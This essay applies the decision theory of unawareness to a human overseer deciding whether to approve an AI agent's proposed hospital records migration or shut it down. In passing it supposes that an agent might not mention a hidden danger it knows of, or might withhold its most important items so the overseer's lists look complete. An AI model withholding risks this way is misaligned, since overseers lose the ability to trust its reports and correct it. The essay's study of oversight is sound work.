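# How a human overseer should act when an AI may foresee possibilities she cannot

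## An overseer who knows her list of possibilities is incomplete

Human oversight of an AI system often comes down to deciding whether to allow an action the system proposes or shut the system down. The usual advice is to list what might happen, judge how likely each possibility is, and choose the option that does best on balance. This advice assumes that the list is complete. But an overseer may have good reason to think hers is incomplete, because an AI system may take account of possibilities that have never occurred to her. What is it rational for her to do if she knows this about the system but doesn't know what those possibilities are?

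Computer scientists, economists and philosophers call this problem unawareness, and have mostly studied it without AI overseers in mind. Formal work goes back to a 1988 paper by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern. According to Schipper's survey chapter *Awareness* (2014), computer scientists wanted a logic for humans or machines with limited powers of reasoning, while economists wanted, more narrowly, to describe people who make no mistakes about anything they can conceive of but fail to conceive of some things. Philosophers took up the subject later. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefansson remark that limited awareness seems at first sight impossible to treat systematically, since nobody controls which contingencies she has in mind at a given moment.

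### The decision as the overseer sees it

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an AI agent proposes to move a hospital's patient records from an old computer system to a new one. If the migration goes ahead, the hospital and its patients gain 10. The overseer knows of one fault that could spoil it, which has a 10% chance of occurring and would cause a loss of 20. Shutting the agent down leaves everything as it was, for a value of 0. She can also pay 1 for an independent review before deciding. The structure of the case comes from *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), in which the economists Grant and Quiggin use it to study the approval of projects that may harm the environment.

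A state is one complete way the world might be, as far as it bears on the decision. The overseer's list has two: the fault occurs, or it does not. An act assigns a result to every state. Approving the migration gives 10 if there is no fault and 10 − 20 = −10 if there is one, while shutting down gives 0 either way. The expected value of an act is the average of its results, each weighted by the chance of its state:

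Expected value of approving = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8

An overseer who maximises expected value will approve, because 8 is greater than 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* discusses alternatives to that rule, but most of them start from the same kind of list of possibilities, so switching to one would not help her much when her list is incomplete.

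### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

So far the overseer has faced risk, meaning she has listed the possibilities and knows their chances. Suppose instead that the software supplier cannot tell her how likely the fault is. She then faces ambiguity, meaning the possibilities are on her list but some of their chances are unknown. If p is the chance of the fault, approval is worth 10 − 20p, which is better than shutting down for any p below one half. If she is confident that p is between 5% and 30%, she can conclude that approval is worth between 4 and 9 without knowing p exactly.

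An overseer is unaware of a relevant possibility when it is missing from her list because she does not have it in mind at all. In the survey *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014), a person is unaware of an event when she cannot describe it using the states on her own list. *The Anatomy of Ignorance*, a study of people who cannot identify future states that may matter a great deal to them, calls this condition ignorance. Unawareness does not imply poor reasoning. The people in *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024), for instance, reason with perfect logic about everything they are aware of.

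It is easy to confuse being unaware of a possibility with giving it no chance. Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, separates the two by looking at choices. Someone who is certain that the fault will not occur does not care what a contract pays if it does occur, but she cares a good deal what the contract pays if it does not. Someone unaware of the fault is indifferent on both counts, because neither the fault nor its absence figures in her thinking. (The test works only in principle, since describing the contract to her would put the fault in her mind.)

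### The same decision with nothing left out

Now suppose that in some hospitals the old records system also supplies dosage tables to the infusion pumps through an undocumented connection. There is a 20% chance that this hospital has one. If it does, the fault still has a 10% chance of occurring, but it corrupts drug doses and causes a loss of 600 instead of 20. The overseer has never thought of such a connection.

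Economists would use "full game" for the decision with every possibility included, and "perceived game" for the smaller version the overseer has in mind. They call a decision a game even when it involves only one person and chance. The two compare as follows.

| State | Chance in the full game | Chance in the perceived game | Result of approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden connection, no fault | 72% | 90% | 10 |
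| No hidden connection, fault | 8% | 10% | −10 |
| Hidden connection, no fault | 18% | not on her list | 10 |
| Hidden connection, fault | 2% | not on her list | −590 |

In the full game, approval is worth 10 − 0.02 × 600 − 0.08 × 20 = −3.6, so she would do better to shut the agent down. "Approve the migration" is the same action in both games, but it is worth 8 in one and −3.6 in the other. Schipper gives the similar example of someone considering whether to buy a firm. The purchase is a single action, but its apparent value depends on which of the firm's opportunities and liabilities the buyer has noticed, perhaps by reading the fine print.

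The overseer's arithmetic is correct, and her 10% is right given the states she knows about. Removing the two states with the hidden connection leaves 72% and 8%, which become 90% and 10% when scaled up to add to 100%. Grant and Quiggin model unawareness this way, by deleting branches from the decision tree and keeping the relative chances of those that remain.

Checking her work more carefully would not help. Approval still comes out ahead at any probability of the fault up to 50%. In the perceived game a review has nothing to find, so paying for it only lowers her payoff from 8 to 7. Grant and Quiggin make the general point that no rule can do better than maximising expected value when measured inside the perceived game, and most alternatives do worse. Caution about things she has not thought of will therefore always look wasteful to her, however much she needs it.

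She would also be slow to learn from experience. If she approved a run of separate migrations with these odds, 98 in 100 would end in a way she had foreseen. After thirty migrations, there would be about a 55% chance that she had not yet seen the loss of 600. When the loss came, it would be a surprise in the technical sense, meaning a relevant possibility that was missing from the perceived game and comes to light later. By then she would already have approved the migration.

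### Grounds for suspecting a gap

An overseer may have awareness of unawareness, meaning that she judges there are relevant possibilities she has not thought of, without knowing which. *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* (Schipper, 2022) gives the example of a German who hears an Inuit say that "muruaneq", a kind of soft, deep snow, fell today. The German cannot picture what would make the statement true or false, but he can tell that he is missing something. An overseer who meets an unfamiliar term in an AI agent's plan is in much the same position.

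An overseer can use past experience to judge whether her list of possibilities is likely to be incomplete, even though she can't see what is missing from it. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, prove that in their formal model of belief nobody can believe that there is something she is unaware of, and they turn to induction instead. A person who has met surprises before has some reason to expect more. She also sees that other people overlook things, and has no obvious reason to think herself exempt. Induction can also support the opposite conclusion. Someone who has done the same routine job many times without a surprise may reasonably treat her list as complete for practical purposes. So the overseer has to ask what sort of decision she is facing. A first migration run by a new AI agent looks less like a routine job than the fiftieth run by a familiar one.

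Past surprises may persuade her by induction that something is missing from her list, but she cannot infer from them that it has a 20% chance or could cause a loss of 600. Grant and Quiggin concede that this kind of reasoning supplies no well-defined probabilities, so although she has reason to distrust the 8, she cannot add the missing item to the sum and calculate a replacement.

### Why the AI's greater awareness differs from more data

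Suppose the AI agent has test logs that show whether the known fault will occur. The logs give better information about a possibility already on the overseer's list, so she can calculate their value before she reads them. With the logs, she would approve if the fault was not going to occur, which has a probability of 90%, and shut the agent down otherwise. Her expected value would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, compared with 8 without the logs, so the logs are worth up to 1 to her. If instead the agent has a model of the hospital that includes the hidden pump connection, she cannot calculate the value of that information, because her perceived game has no branch in which the connection appears.

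Schipper draws the same distinction for human experts. People consult a doctor partly because she may know whether they have a certain disease, and partly because she may be aware of diseases and treatments they have never heard of. An expert can have one of these advantages without the other. One of Schipper's models has a generalist, who is aware of more things but does not know whether they are true, and a specialist, who is aware of fewer things but knows the answer to a question about them. An AI agent could well be a generalist about hospitals. It might allow for undocumented pump connections in general without knowing whether this hospital has one. Even so, mentioning the possibility would help the overseer a lot, because she could then send someone to look.

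The AI may also be unaware of things the overseer is aware of. In the standard example, which Schipper uses throughout his survey, the owner of a firm is aware of a possible lawsuit that would take $20 off a share worth $100, and a potential buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would add $20. Each is unaware of the possibility the other is considering, but knows that the other is missing something. The overseer may likewise know things about the hospital, such as the habits of the night staff, that the agent's model doesn't include.

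The better-informed party may also have different interests from the overseer's. Grant and Quiggin extend their model to a regulator who must rule on a project that someone else proposes. The proponent collects the benefit, and society bears any damage. If the proponent expects the regulator to approve anyway, he has nothing to gain from a study, which costs him money and can only turn up reasons for rejection. An AI agent may not resemble such a proponent at all, but the overseer cannot assume that an agent that knows of the hidden connection would mention it, or would weigh it as the hospital does. The agent's proposal alone is therefore weak evidence that the migration is safe.

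### Four responses and the evidence for them

She has four main responses. The first is a precautionary default, a rule that excludes actions that could bring unfavourable surprises unless a stated condition is met. The second is shutdown by default, under which the AI stays off or stops unless she has positive grounds to let it act. The best-known model of this is the off-switch game, in which a machine chooses whether to leave a human free to turn it off. The third is bounded deference, under which she lets the AI decide within limits she sets in advance. The fourth is to add a catch-all state to her list, a placeholder for "something not on my list". Philosophers dispute whether such placeholders are legitimate, as de Canson explains in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*.

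Several kinds of evidence bear on these responses, and they help answer different questions. A proof shows what follows from a set of definitions. The result about believing in one's own unawareness, for example, holds for one way of representing unawareness, but Grant and Quiggin themselves point out that it fails under Fagin and Halpern's. A proof cannot show how often real overseers miss something or how much that harms them.

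With a decision model or a game model, a theorist can compare rules of conduct from the standpoint of someone who sees the full game, which is how one gets −3.6. The overseer cannot see the full game, but Grant and Quiggin suggest two ways she might still use the comparison. She can treat a rule as advice from a fully aware adviser to someone who can follow the rule but cannot solve the full game. Or she can look at how the rule has performed in similar settings. They call a rule "ecologically rational" when it does better on average in the full game than the rule it is compared with. The result depends on the numbers the modeller chooses. In the hospital case, approval breaks even when the chance of a hidden connection is about 14%. At 5%, approval would be worth 5.1, and the naive overseer would be right to approve, though only by luck.

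In an experiment, the researcher builds the full game and hides part of it from the participants. The researcher can then measure what people do when they suspect or meet a surprise, and whether help from an AI makes reviewers better at catching problems. Such experiments provide the best evidence on whether people can follow a given rule. They don't establish what people ought to do, and volunteers playing for small stakes may not behave like hospital managers.

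Finally, the conduct of AI developers is evidence of what organisations are willing and able to do when their own systems act in ways they did not foresee, with money and reputations at stake. Judging whether they chose well is much harder, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a company had left a system running instead of stopping it, and much of the record consists of the companies' own accounts.

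## Logical results on believing in one's own unawareness

An overseer may suspect that her list of possibilities is incomplete, but it is not obvious that this belief makes sense. If she could say what was missing, she would no longer be unaware of it. Whether she can still believe that something is missing depends on how one models the belief. Grant and Quiggin start from the perceived game and prove that she cannot.

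### Belief in the perceived game

In their model, a history is a sequence of moves by the players and by chance, such as "the overseer approves, the hospital turns out to have a hidden connection, the fault occurs". A player's perceived game leaves out the complete histories she has not thought of, but keeps the order of moves and the payoffs in the rest. She can become aware of more histories as the game goes on, and she never forgets one she has considered.

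A player believes a claim if it is true in every history she considers possible, given what she has observed so far. If nothing were missing from her game, belief would amount to knowledge, because the actual history would always be among those she considers. When that history is missing, she can be certain of something false. For instance, the hospital overseer believes that the result of approving the migration cannot be worse than −10, but the hidden pump connection could make it −590.

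Grant and Quiggin count a player as aware of a claim if she believes it, or believes she does not know it. The overseer is aware of the fault in this sense because she believes she does not know whether it will occur.

### Why she believes that nothing is missing

Grant and Quiggin add the phrase "there exists a claim such that" to the players' language so that it can express "there is something I am unaware of". Because their games are finite, every claim amounts to a list of the histories in which it is true, and one can test whether a claim of a certain kind exists by going through every possible list.

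Suppose the overseer runs this test on herself. Leaving her own choice aside, her two states yield four claims: the fault occurs, the fault does not occur, one or the other happens, and neither happens. She believes that one or the other happens, and for each of the other three, she believes that she does not know it. So she is aware of all four. The full game has four states and yields sixteen claims, but her language has no terms for the hidden connection, so her test leaves out the claims that mention it. She would get the same result in every history she considers. "I am aware of everything" is therefore true in all of them, so by definition she believes it.

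Grant and Quiggin prove in their Proposition 3 that a player can never believe she is unaware of anything. The proof shows the stronger result that the overseer is certain her list is complete. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2009, they also prove that players never consider that they might become more aware later, even though the model lets their awareness grow. An overseer who reasoned like this could meet a surprise in each of ten migrations and still start the eleventh certain that nothing was left to discover.

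Real people do not reason like this, and Grant and Quiggin do not suggest they do. They conclude that a sensible person must use more than deduction from a fixed list of possibilities to reason about her own awareness.

### An older impossibility result

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, had already proved a result that sounds similar but answers a different question. They asked whether a model with one set of states, shared by the theorist and the person she describes, can represent unawareness at all. They impose three conditions:

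- A person who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that she does not know.
- Nobody ever knows, of a specific event, that she is unaware of it.
- A person who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Together, these conditions rule out unawareness in standard models, though each looks harmless alone. Suppose the overseer is unaware of the hidden connection. Then she is also unaware of being unaware of it, so she does not know that the statement "she does not know that she is unaware of the connection" is true. But this statement is true in every state, because nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a specific event. In standard models, a person automatically knows whatever is true in every state, so the overseer would have to know the statement is true. This contradiction means she cannot be unaware of the connection.

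This does not make the overseer's suspicion incoherent. Dekel and colleagues say that a person may well know there is something she is unaware of, but cannot know which event it is. They trace the difficulty to using the same states as both the theorist's descriptions of the world and the person's own. Grant and Quiggin avoid it by giving each player a smaller game of her own. In *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, the states describe the world only in part. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that Dekel and colleagues did not establish their claim, and that standard state spaces can model at least two of three notions of awareness that one might want to model.

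### Logics in which she can know that something is missing

Proposition 3 depends on treating unawareness as missing histories. Fagin and Halpern instead treat it as a gap in what a person can put into words. In their approach, the theorist gives each person a list of the sentences she is aware of. She implicitly knows whatever is true in every state she considers possible, but she knows it explicitly only if the sentence that expresses it is on her list.

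Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, extended this logic so that the list can include the sentence "there is something I am unaware of". One of their examples has an investor, a broker and a single state, in which the NASDAQ index is more likely to rise than to fall tomorrow and Amazon is about to announce a huge increase in earnings. The investor's list contains the sentence about the index and the sentence "there is something that the broker is aware of and I am not", but nothing about Amazon. Both sentences are true in the only state, so he explicitly knows both.

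The investor knows that the broker is aware of something he is not, but there need not be any particular thing, such as the Amazon announcement, that he knows the broker is aware of and he is not. An overseer who trusts that an AI agent has thought of more than she has is in the same position. *A Logic for Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, a later paper with nearly the same title, gives the simplest version of the investor's knowledge: "Ann knows that Bill is aware of something Ann is not aware of".

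So the suspicion is at least consistent. But the investor has it only because the theorist put the right sentence on his list and the sentence happens to be true. The example doesn't explain how he came to think of it. He also considers every state, including the one in which Amazon makes its announcement, and lacks only a sentence for that part of it. This seems a poor description of the hospital overseer, who would have calculated −3.6 instead of 8 if she had considered the states with the hidden connection in any form.

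Halpern and Rêgo corrected a fault in their earlier logic in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009). Under the usual assumptions, a person in the original logic could not be unsure whether she was aware of everything. She knows which sentences she is aware of, so her list of them is the same in every state she considers possible. If the language is also the same in every state, her list covers the whole language in all of those states or in none of them, and she is certain either way. The revised logic lets the language differ from state to state, so the overseer can think it possible that she is aware of everything there is to talk about, and also possible that she is not.

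Walker (2014), in *Unawareness with “possible” possible worlds*, goes further and lets people be wrong about whether they are fully aware. He evaluates claims in two stages. In Grant and Quiggin's account, one contains the person's own conjecture about whether her awareness is complete, and the other contains the assessment of an outside observer who can see whether she is right. This approach fits the overseer best, because she may suspect a gap where there is none or miss one that exists. It leaves open where her conjecture should come from, and Grant and Quiggin propose induction.

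### Two kinds of inductive support

Grant and Quiggin define two kinds of induction. Historical induction supports a claim for a player if she believes it was true at some point in the past and does not believe it was false at any point in the past. Induction over individuals supports a claim about her if she believes the same is true of every other player.

Proposition 4 applies the historical version to her own surprises. Suppose that halfway through an earlier migration the overseer learned that the supplier could lock the database remotely, which had never occurred to her. Looking back, she can see that the claim "there is something I am unaware of" was true when she approved that migration. Grant and Quiggin add that nobody can know this claim to be false, and conclude that historical induction supports it for any player who has become more aware at least once.

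It is not clear that the proof works as it stands. By Proposition 3, the overseer believes at any moment that she is missing nothing. After a quiet month she would believe the same about that month, and therefore that the claim had been false in the past, so the definition would no longer apply. Grant and Quiggin mention quiet periods as a possible exception in their informal description of the argument, but the proof does not allow for them. Counting only the periods in which a later surprise exposed a gap would save the result, but it would ignore all the evidence against the claim.

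Proposition 5 applies induction over individuals to a game with two players. If one player believes that the other has overlooked something, the induction supports the claim that the first player has overlooked something too. The proof is short because "every other player" is a single person, but this also means that the first player is generalising from one case. For the induction to work in a larger group, the overseer would have to believe that every one of her colleagues had overlooked something.

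### The speculative trade

Grant and Quiggin use the sale of a $100 share, mentioned earlier, to show how a player might act on this support. The buyer has overlooked a possible lawsuit, and the owner a possible innovation. Grant and Quiggin adapt the example from Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, whose early paper on it is *Interactive Unawareness and Speculative Trade* (2003).

| What happens | Who considers it | Buyer's result from the sale | Owner's result, compared with keeping the share |
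|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | both | 0 | 0 |
| Innovation only | buyer | +$20 | −$20 |
| Lawsuit only | owner | −$20 | +$20 |
| Both | nobody | 0 | 0 |

In the buyer's perceived game she might gain $20 and cannot lose anything, so she makes the offer. The owner thinks that selling might save her from a $20 loss and gives up nothing, so she accepts. Neither finds the other's willingness suspicious, because each assumes that the other considers neither the innovation nor the lawsuit and so does not care whether the sale happens. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper propose that a player should choose an action if it is at least as good as the alternative in every case she considers and better in some. Under that principle the sale goes ahead, although it only moves money between the two.

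Grant and Quiggin do not find the principle compelling here. The buyer can see that the owner has overlooked the innovation that makes selling a mistake for the owner. By symmetry, the buyer has some reason to think that the owner is aware of something that would make buying a mistake. The buyer can therefore adopt the rule "do not trade if the other side may know of something that would cost me". If either party follows this rule, there is no sale. Grant and Quiggin call such a rule a heuristic constraint. It excludes certain actions whenever induction supports a stated claim, and the player then picks the best of the remaining actions.

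Whether the rule is ecologically rational depends on the full game. With several players, it is ecologically rational for a player if her expected payoff in that game is at least as high with her own constraints as without them, while everyone else's constraints stay the same. Suppose the innovation has a 10% chance and the lawsuit 30%. The share is then worth 100 + 0.1 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = $96, and a buyer who pays $100 loses $4 on average. The rule is ecologically rational for the buyer because it prevents that loss. It is not ecologically rational for an owner who follows it, because she keeps a share worth $96 when she could have had $100. With the chances reversed, the rule would suit the owner and not the buyer. Yet induction supports the worrying claim equally well for both, and the claim is true of both.

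Grant and Quiggin argue that their rule forbids trade between people who are aware of different things only where there are no gains from trade, as in this example. If both parties expect to benefit, neither generally has reason to think that the benefit would disappear under full awareness, and one party's willingness to trade does not show that she is aware of something bad for the other. The hospital migration looks more like a trade with mutual gains, because nobody else loses the 10 that the hospital gains. The overseer therefore cannot infer from an agent's eagerness to proceed that it has noticed a danger. But she cannot infer that there is no danger either, because the hospital's wiring can cause a loss just as an opponent can.

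### How little the support costs

People usually test an inductive claim by looking for exceptions. A single white raven would refute "all ravens are black". But nothing the overseer could observe would refute "there is something I am unaware of", because a month without surprises is what she would expect if the gap had not yet come to light. A claim that can never fail a test gains support too easily. Under Grant and Quiggin's definition, someone who has met one surprise in a thousand decisions has the same support for the claim as someone who meets one every week.

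The claim is also too general to guide a choice. Shutting the agent down could also have unforeseen consequences, for instance if the night staff already relied on the new records system. If a possible surprise were enough to exclude an action, the overseer would have to exclude both actions. Grant and Quiggin accept that this kind of reasoning could be paralysing if taken to an extreme. The overseer needs a reason to expect relevant surprises from one action and not from the other. Grant and Quiggin call a claim relevant if whether it is true affects what the player can expect from the rest of the game.

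Even then, induction does not show whether the surprise will be good or bad. Grant and Quiggin's research funding example shows how much this matters. A funder can pay for a development project that she fully understands, with a value of 0, or for one of several research projects, all of which look worse in her perceived game. Experience tells her that research may have consequences she has not thought of. She sets a research budget, say 5, and considers the development project only if every research project has an expected loss greater than 5. If the research projects have expected losses of 3 and 7, she funds the first.

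The funder's rule is ecologically rational if unforeseen discoveries are worth at least 5 on average and tend to be worth more in projects that already look better. As in the speculative trade, the premise is that the decision maker may be unaware of something relevant. But the funder uses this premise to rule out the option she understands best, while the buyer uses it to rule out the one she understands least. Grant and Quiggin next discuss the precautionary principle, which requires the further assumption that most surprises are unpleasant.

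### The Small World Principle

To stop the suspicion spreading to every decision, Grant and Quiggin propose the Small World Principle. A player may treat "I am aware of everything relevant" as inductively justified whenever the complexity of the rest of the game, as she perceives it, does not exceed a fixed threshold. They do not choose a particular measure of complexity, but they require it to be zero when the game is over, to fall as a player makes her moves, and not to fall when she becomes aware of more.

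The threshold comes from experience. A player may have found that whenever something unforeseen mattered, she noticed it at least three moves before it happened. If the current game will end within three moves, she has some reason to think that nothing relevant is still hidden. Similarly, an overseer of a ward-by-ward migration could be most suspicious at the start and relax as the last wards approached, provided that earlier projects had given her the same amount of warning.

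This is an improvement because the overseer can now distinguish a routine job from an unfamiliar one. Her record can also count against her, since a surprise that arrived without warning would be a reason to lower the threshold. Grant and Quiggin acknowledge that the principle cannot guarantee against surprises. A more serious difficulty is that she can measure only the complexity of the game she perceives. By the third property, adding the histories she has missed can never make the game simpler, so any error from missing them makes the problem look simpler than it is. Because she has overlooked the pumps, the hospital migration has two states in her perceived game rather than the four in the full game, and it might pass as a small world.

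The three properties also leave out the stakes. The decision to approve an irreversible action may be the last move in a short game, and so count as simple, whether the worst result is a lost afternoon or wrong drug doses for a whole ward. An overseer who used the principle would have to set a lower threshold where mistakes do more harm, and Grant and Quiggin give no method for setting it.

### When the other party is a more capable AI

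Proposition 5 assumes that the other player is much like oneself. Grant and Quiggin allow for exceptions. They say that the complexity threshold can be higher for one player than for another, and that a player who is better at reasoning about the problem may conclude that she is aware of everything relevant even though the other is not. If the more capable player is an AI, it may reach this conclusion about itself while the overseer remains unaware of something relevant.

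The proposition applies only if the overseer believes that the AI has overlooked something. If the AI is so thorough that she has never caught it missing anything, the proposition gives her no support for doubting her own list, even though she has more reason than ever to doubt it. If she has caught it missing something, the argument for doubting her list is stronger than it would be if she and the AI were equally aware, because a system that usually considers more than she does still missed something.

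She may have direct evidence instead. Halpern and Rêgo give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist, knowing that the oncologist is aware of things that could help and that he himself is not. The doctor does not have to infer his own oversights from the oncologist's. Grant and Quiggin's model cannot represent his belief, because a player in it can believe that others have considered a history only if she has considered it herself. Halpern and Rêgo's logic can represent the belief, but the doctor's evidence for it comes from outside the logic, from what he knows of the oncologist's training and results.

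An overseer could collect similar evidence. Suppose that before each of forty earlier jobs she listed everything she thought might matter, and then compared her list with the agent's. In twelve cases the agent's list included something relevant that she had missed. The claim "the agent tends to think of things I have missed" could have failed this test, unlike the claim in Proposition 4, because the count could have been zero. The evidence also comes in degrees, since twelve cases in forty are more worrying than one. Whether she may turn this record into a probability for the next job is a matter for decision theory. The record also depends on the agent's candour, because an agent that withheld its most important items would make her lists look more complete than they were.

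The record also doesn't settle what she should do. In the speculative trade, the buyer concluded from symmetry that the owner was aware of something she was not, and that she would lose money by trading. The overseer's forty comparisons support only the first conclusion. The second followed because whatever one party gained in the trade, the other lost. The doctor also believes that the other party has thought of more than he has, and he sends his patient to her for that reason. To judge which case she is in, the overseer could check how many of the twelve items were reasons against the agent's own proposals. If none were, she has some reason to think that her position is closer to the buyer's than to the doctor's.

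## Decision theory with a catch-all state for the unforeseen

An overseer who has missed something relevant in twelve of forty earlier jobs has reason to expect to miss something again. To use this in a calculation, she can add a catch-all state for whatever she cannot describe, but she must then decide how likely and how bad it is.

### "None of the above" as a consequence

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, build states from actions and consequences. They add x, meaning "none of the above", to the consequences a person knows of. It may stand for one unknown consequence, many or none, and she cannot tell which. A state then specifies the consequence of each available action, which may be x.

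The hospital overseer can approve the migration or shut the agent down. She knows of three possible consequences: the records move safely, the fault damages them, or everything stays as it was. Adding x gives each action four possible consequences, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 states, compared with nine without x. She can rule out all but six of the 16, because shutting the agent down will not move any records and she assumes that approving the migration will not leave everything as it was.

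| If she approves | If she shuts the agent down | Can she describe the state fully? |
|---|---|---|
| The records move safely | Everything stays as it was | yes |
| The fault damages them | Everything stays as it was | yes |
| Something not on her list | Everything stays as it was | no |
| The records move safely | Something not on her list | no |
| The fault damages them | Something not on her list | no |
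| Something not on her list | Something not on her list | no |

So "something I haven't thought of" covers four different states, and they do not all count against approval.

Adding x to the consequences in an ordinary decision model does not give the same result, as Karni and Vierø explain. The overseer would have to rank an option that yields x for certain, even in states where everything that happens was already on her list. No one could deliver an unheard-of outcome in such a state. Karni and Vierø therefore allow an option to yield x only in states that already contain x, where something new has turned up. An ordinary model also fixes its states in advance, so it has no "discovery" event to which she could assign a probability.

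### The axioms and the formula

Karni and Vierø derive the overseer's probability for x and her utility for it from conditions on her preferences, rather than assuming them. Three of the conditions are standard in expected utility theory. First, she ranks all her options consistently. Second, a small enough chance of any option, however good or bad, can be outweighed. Third, if she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it after mixing each with the same third option in the same proportions. An overseer who regards some unforeseen disasters as infinitely bad violates the second condition, so the theory does not apply to her.

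Four more conditions adapt the theory to the enlarged set of states:

- She does not care how someone puts a lottery together, as long as it gives the same chances of the same consequences in every state.
- If two options differ in only one state, she ranks them by what they give her in that state.
- She is not indifferent between all options.
- In the states that contain x, her ranking of x against known consequences does not depend on what an option pays in the states she can describe fully.

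The last condition, which Karni and Vierø call separability, allows x to have a single utility. They prove that the seven conditions hold exactly when she prefers an option μ to an option λ if and only if

Σ(s ∈ Cᴬ) π(s)U(φₛ(μ)) + Σ(s ∈ Ĉᴬ∖Cᴬ) π(s)U∗(φₛ(μ)) > Σ(s ∈ Cᴬ) π(s)U(φₛ(λ)) + Σ(s ∈ Ĉᴬ∖Cᴬ) π(s)U∗(φₛ(λ))

Here Cᴬ is the set of states she can describe fully, and Ĉᴬ∖Cᴬ is the set of states that contain x. π(s) is the probability of state s, and φₛ(μ) gives the probability of each consequence if she picks μ in state s. U turns those probabilities into an expected utility. U∗ does the same and assigns the same utilities as U to all known consequences, but it also assigns a utility, u∗(x), to x.

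This is expected utility with one extra parameter. Suppose the overseer thinks that only approval could lead to something unlisted, and that it would do so with probability e. Approval is then worth (1 − e) × 8 + e × u∗(x), which equals the 8 from her original calculation when e is zero. A low u∗(x) represents fear of the unknown and a high one represents excitement.

### Choices that would reveal the two numbers

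To find e, someone could ask the overseer to list every outcome she can think of, then offer her a choice between $100 if the actual outcome is not on the list and a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning $100. If she is indifferent when the ticket has a 5% chance, her e is 5%. The bet can be settled because anyone can check the actual outcome against the list afterwards.

Measuring her u∗(x) requires a stranger test. Suppose something unlisted has happened, and she must choose between a certain loss of 10 and a gamble with a 1 in 50 chance of the new outcome, whatever it is, and otherwise nothing. If she is indifferent, u∗(x) is −500. Nobody could run this test in a hospital, because nobody can impose or undo a disaster to carry out the gamble, but someone could at least ask her which she would choose.

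Karni and Vierø also describe choices that would show that she has x in mind at all. A patient may bet that a new drug is more likely to work than an old one and still take the old one. If she considered only success and failure, choosing between the drugs would be equivalent to choosing between the bets, and she would take the new drug. She probably fears side effects nobody has seen yet. An overseer who would rather bet on the AI agent than on a human contractor to move the records safely, but hires the contractor anyway, may have a similar fear.

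These tests measure her attitudes, not the quality of her evidence. An overseer with an e of 0.1% and another with an e of 10% could both satisfy all seven conditions.

### Beliefs after a discovery

When the overseer learns of a possibility she hadn't listed, she has to revise her probabilities to include it. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this before they added the catch-all. In ordinary Bayesian learning, a person rules out possibilities and scales up the probabilities of the rest. When her awareness grows, she does the reverse by adding possibilities and scaling down the old ones in proportion, so their relative likelihoods stay the same. If the hospital overseer learns that there may be a hidden pump connection and gives it a 20% chance, her 90% and 10% become the 72% and 8% of the full game, still in the ratio 9 to 1.

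With a catch-all, she must also judge how likely it is that possibilities remain undiscovered. Suppose that for a different migration she lists three possibilities in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1 and gives the catch-all 10%. She then discovers a fourth and gives it 6%. Karni and Vierø allow her sense of her own ignorance to shrink, stay the same or grow after such a discovery.

| Possibility | Before | Ignorance shrinks | Ignorance unchanged | Ignorance grows |
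|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes on time | 54% | 54% | 50.4% | 47.4% |
| Finishes late | 27% | 27% | 25.2% | 23.7% |
| Fails | 9% | 9% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| The new possibility | not on her list | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Something still not on her list | 10% | 4% | 10% | 15% |

The ratio of 6 to 3 to 1 holds in every column. Karni and Vierø compare the shrinking case to the exploration of the Earth, where each region discovered left fewer to find. Discovering the structure of DNA had the opposite effect, because it raised questions nobody had been able to ask. Finding one undocumented connection in a hospital seems closer to the DNA case, since it suggests the documentation is unreliable.

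The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, note that it leaves the revised probabilities partly open and suggest a further assumption to narrow them down. In the hospital, the 20% would have to come from someone who knows how often such connections occur.

In *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, Vierø (2021) extends the approach to decisions over many periods and finds that a person who expects her awareness to grow cannot make a complete plan that is sure to remain the best one. That person may later change the plan and still think it was right given what she was aware of when she made it. An overseer who gives standing approval for a long series of migrations should therefore expect to revisit it.

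### Discoveries that change the old ratios

Many philosophers have adopted much the same rule. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that it is compelling only under the assumptions its advocates introduce, and is not a general requirement of rationality.

In the hospital example, keeping the ratio between the old probabilities fixed can give the wrong answer. Suppose the overseer divides the possibilities by outcome, with a 90% chance of a safe migration and a 10% chance of ordinary damage from the fault. She then learns of the pump connection and concludes that one fault in five would corrupt drug doses. The fault is no more likely than before, so its 10% should split into 8% for ordinary damage and 2% for corrupted doses, and the 90% should not change. The ratio of safe migration to ordinary damage therefore rises from 9:1 to more than 11:1. If she kept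 it at 9:1 and gave corrupted doses 2%, a safe migration would get 88.2% and ordinary damage 9.8%. The chance of a fault would then rise to 11.8% merely because she had learned that faults can be worse than she thought.

Yet the rule worked well when she sorted her possibilities by whether the connection exists. Whether it gives the right answer depends on which possibilities she counts as old, and she may have no clear way to decide. Steele and Stefánsson make the related point that growing awareness blurs the boundary between a person's old and new commitments.

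A new possibility can also change the meaning of evidence she already has. Suppose a test run produced error messages, which she took as a sign of the fault. A colleague then mentions that the monitoring software sometimes produces such messages by itself, which she had never considered. She should now think the fault less likely relative to its absence.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction would save the general version of the rule, which the philosopher Richard Bradley endorses. She thinks we have to consider people's attitudes towards propositions they are unaware of. On a view like hers, one could say that the overseer's 10% already applied to faults of every kind, including kinds she had never imagined.

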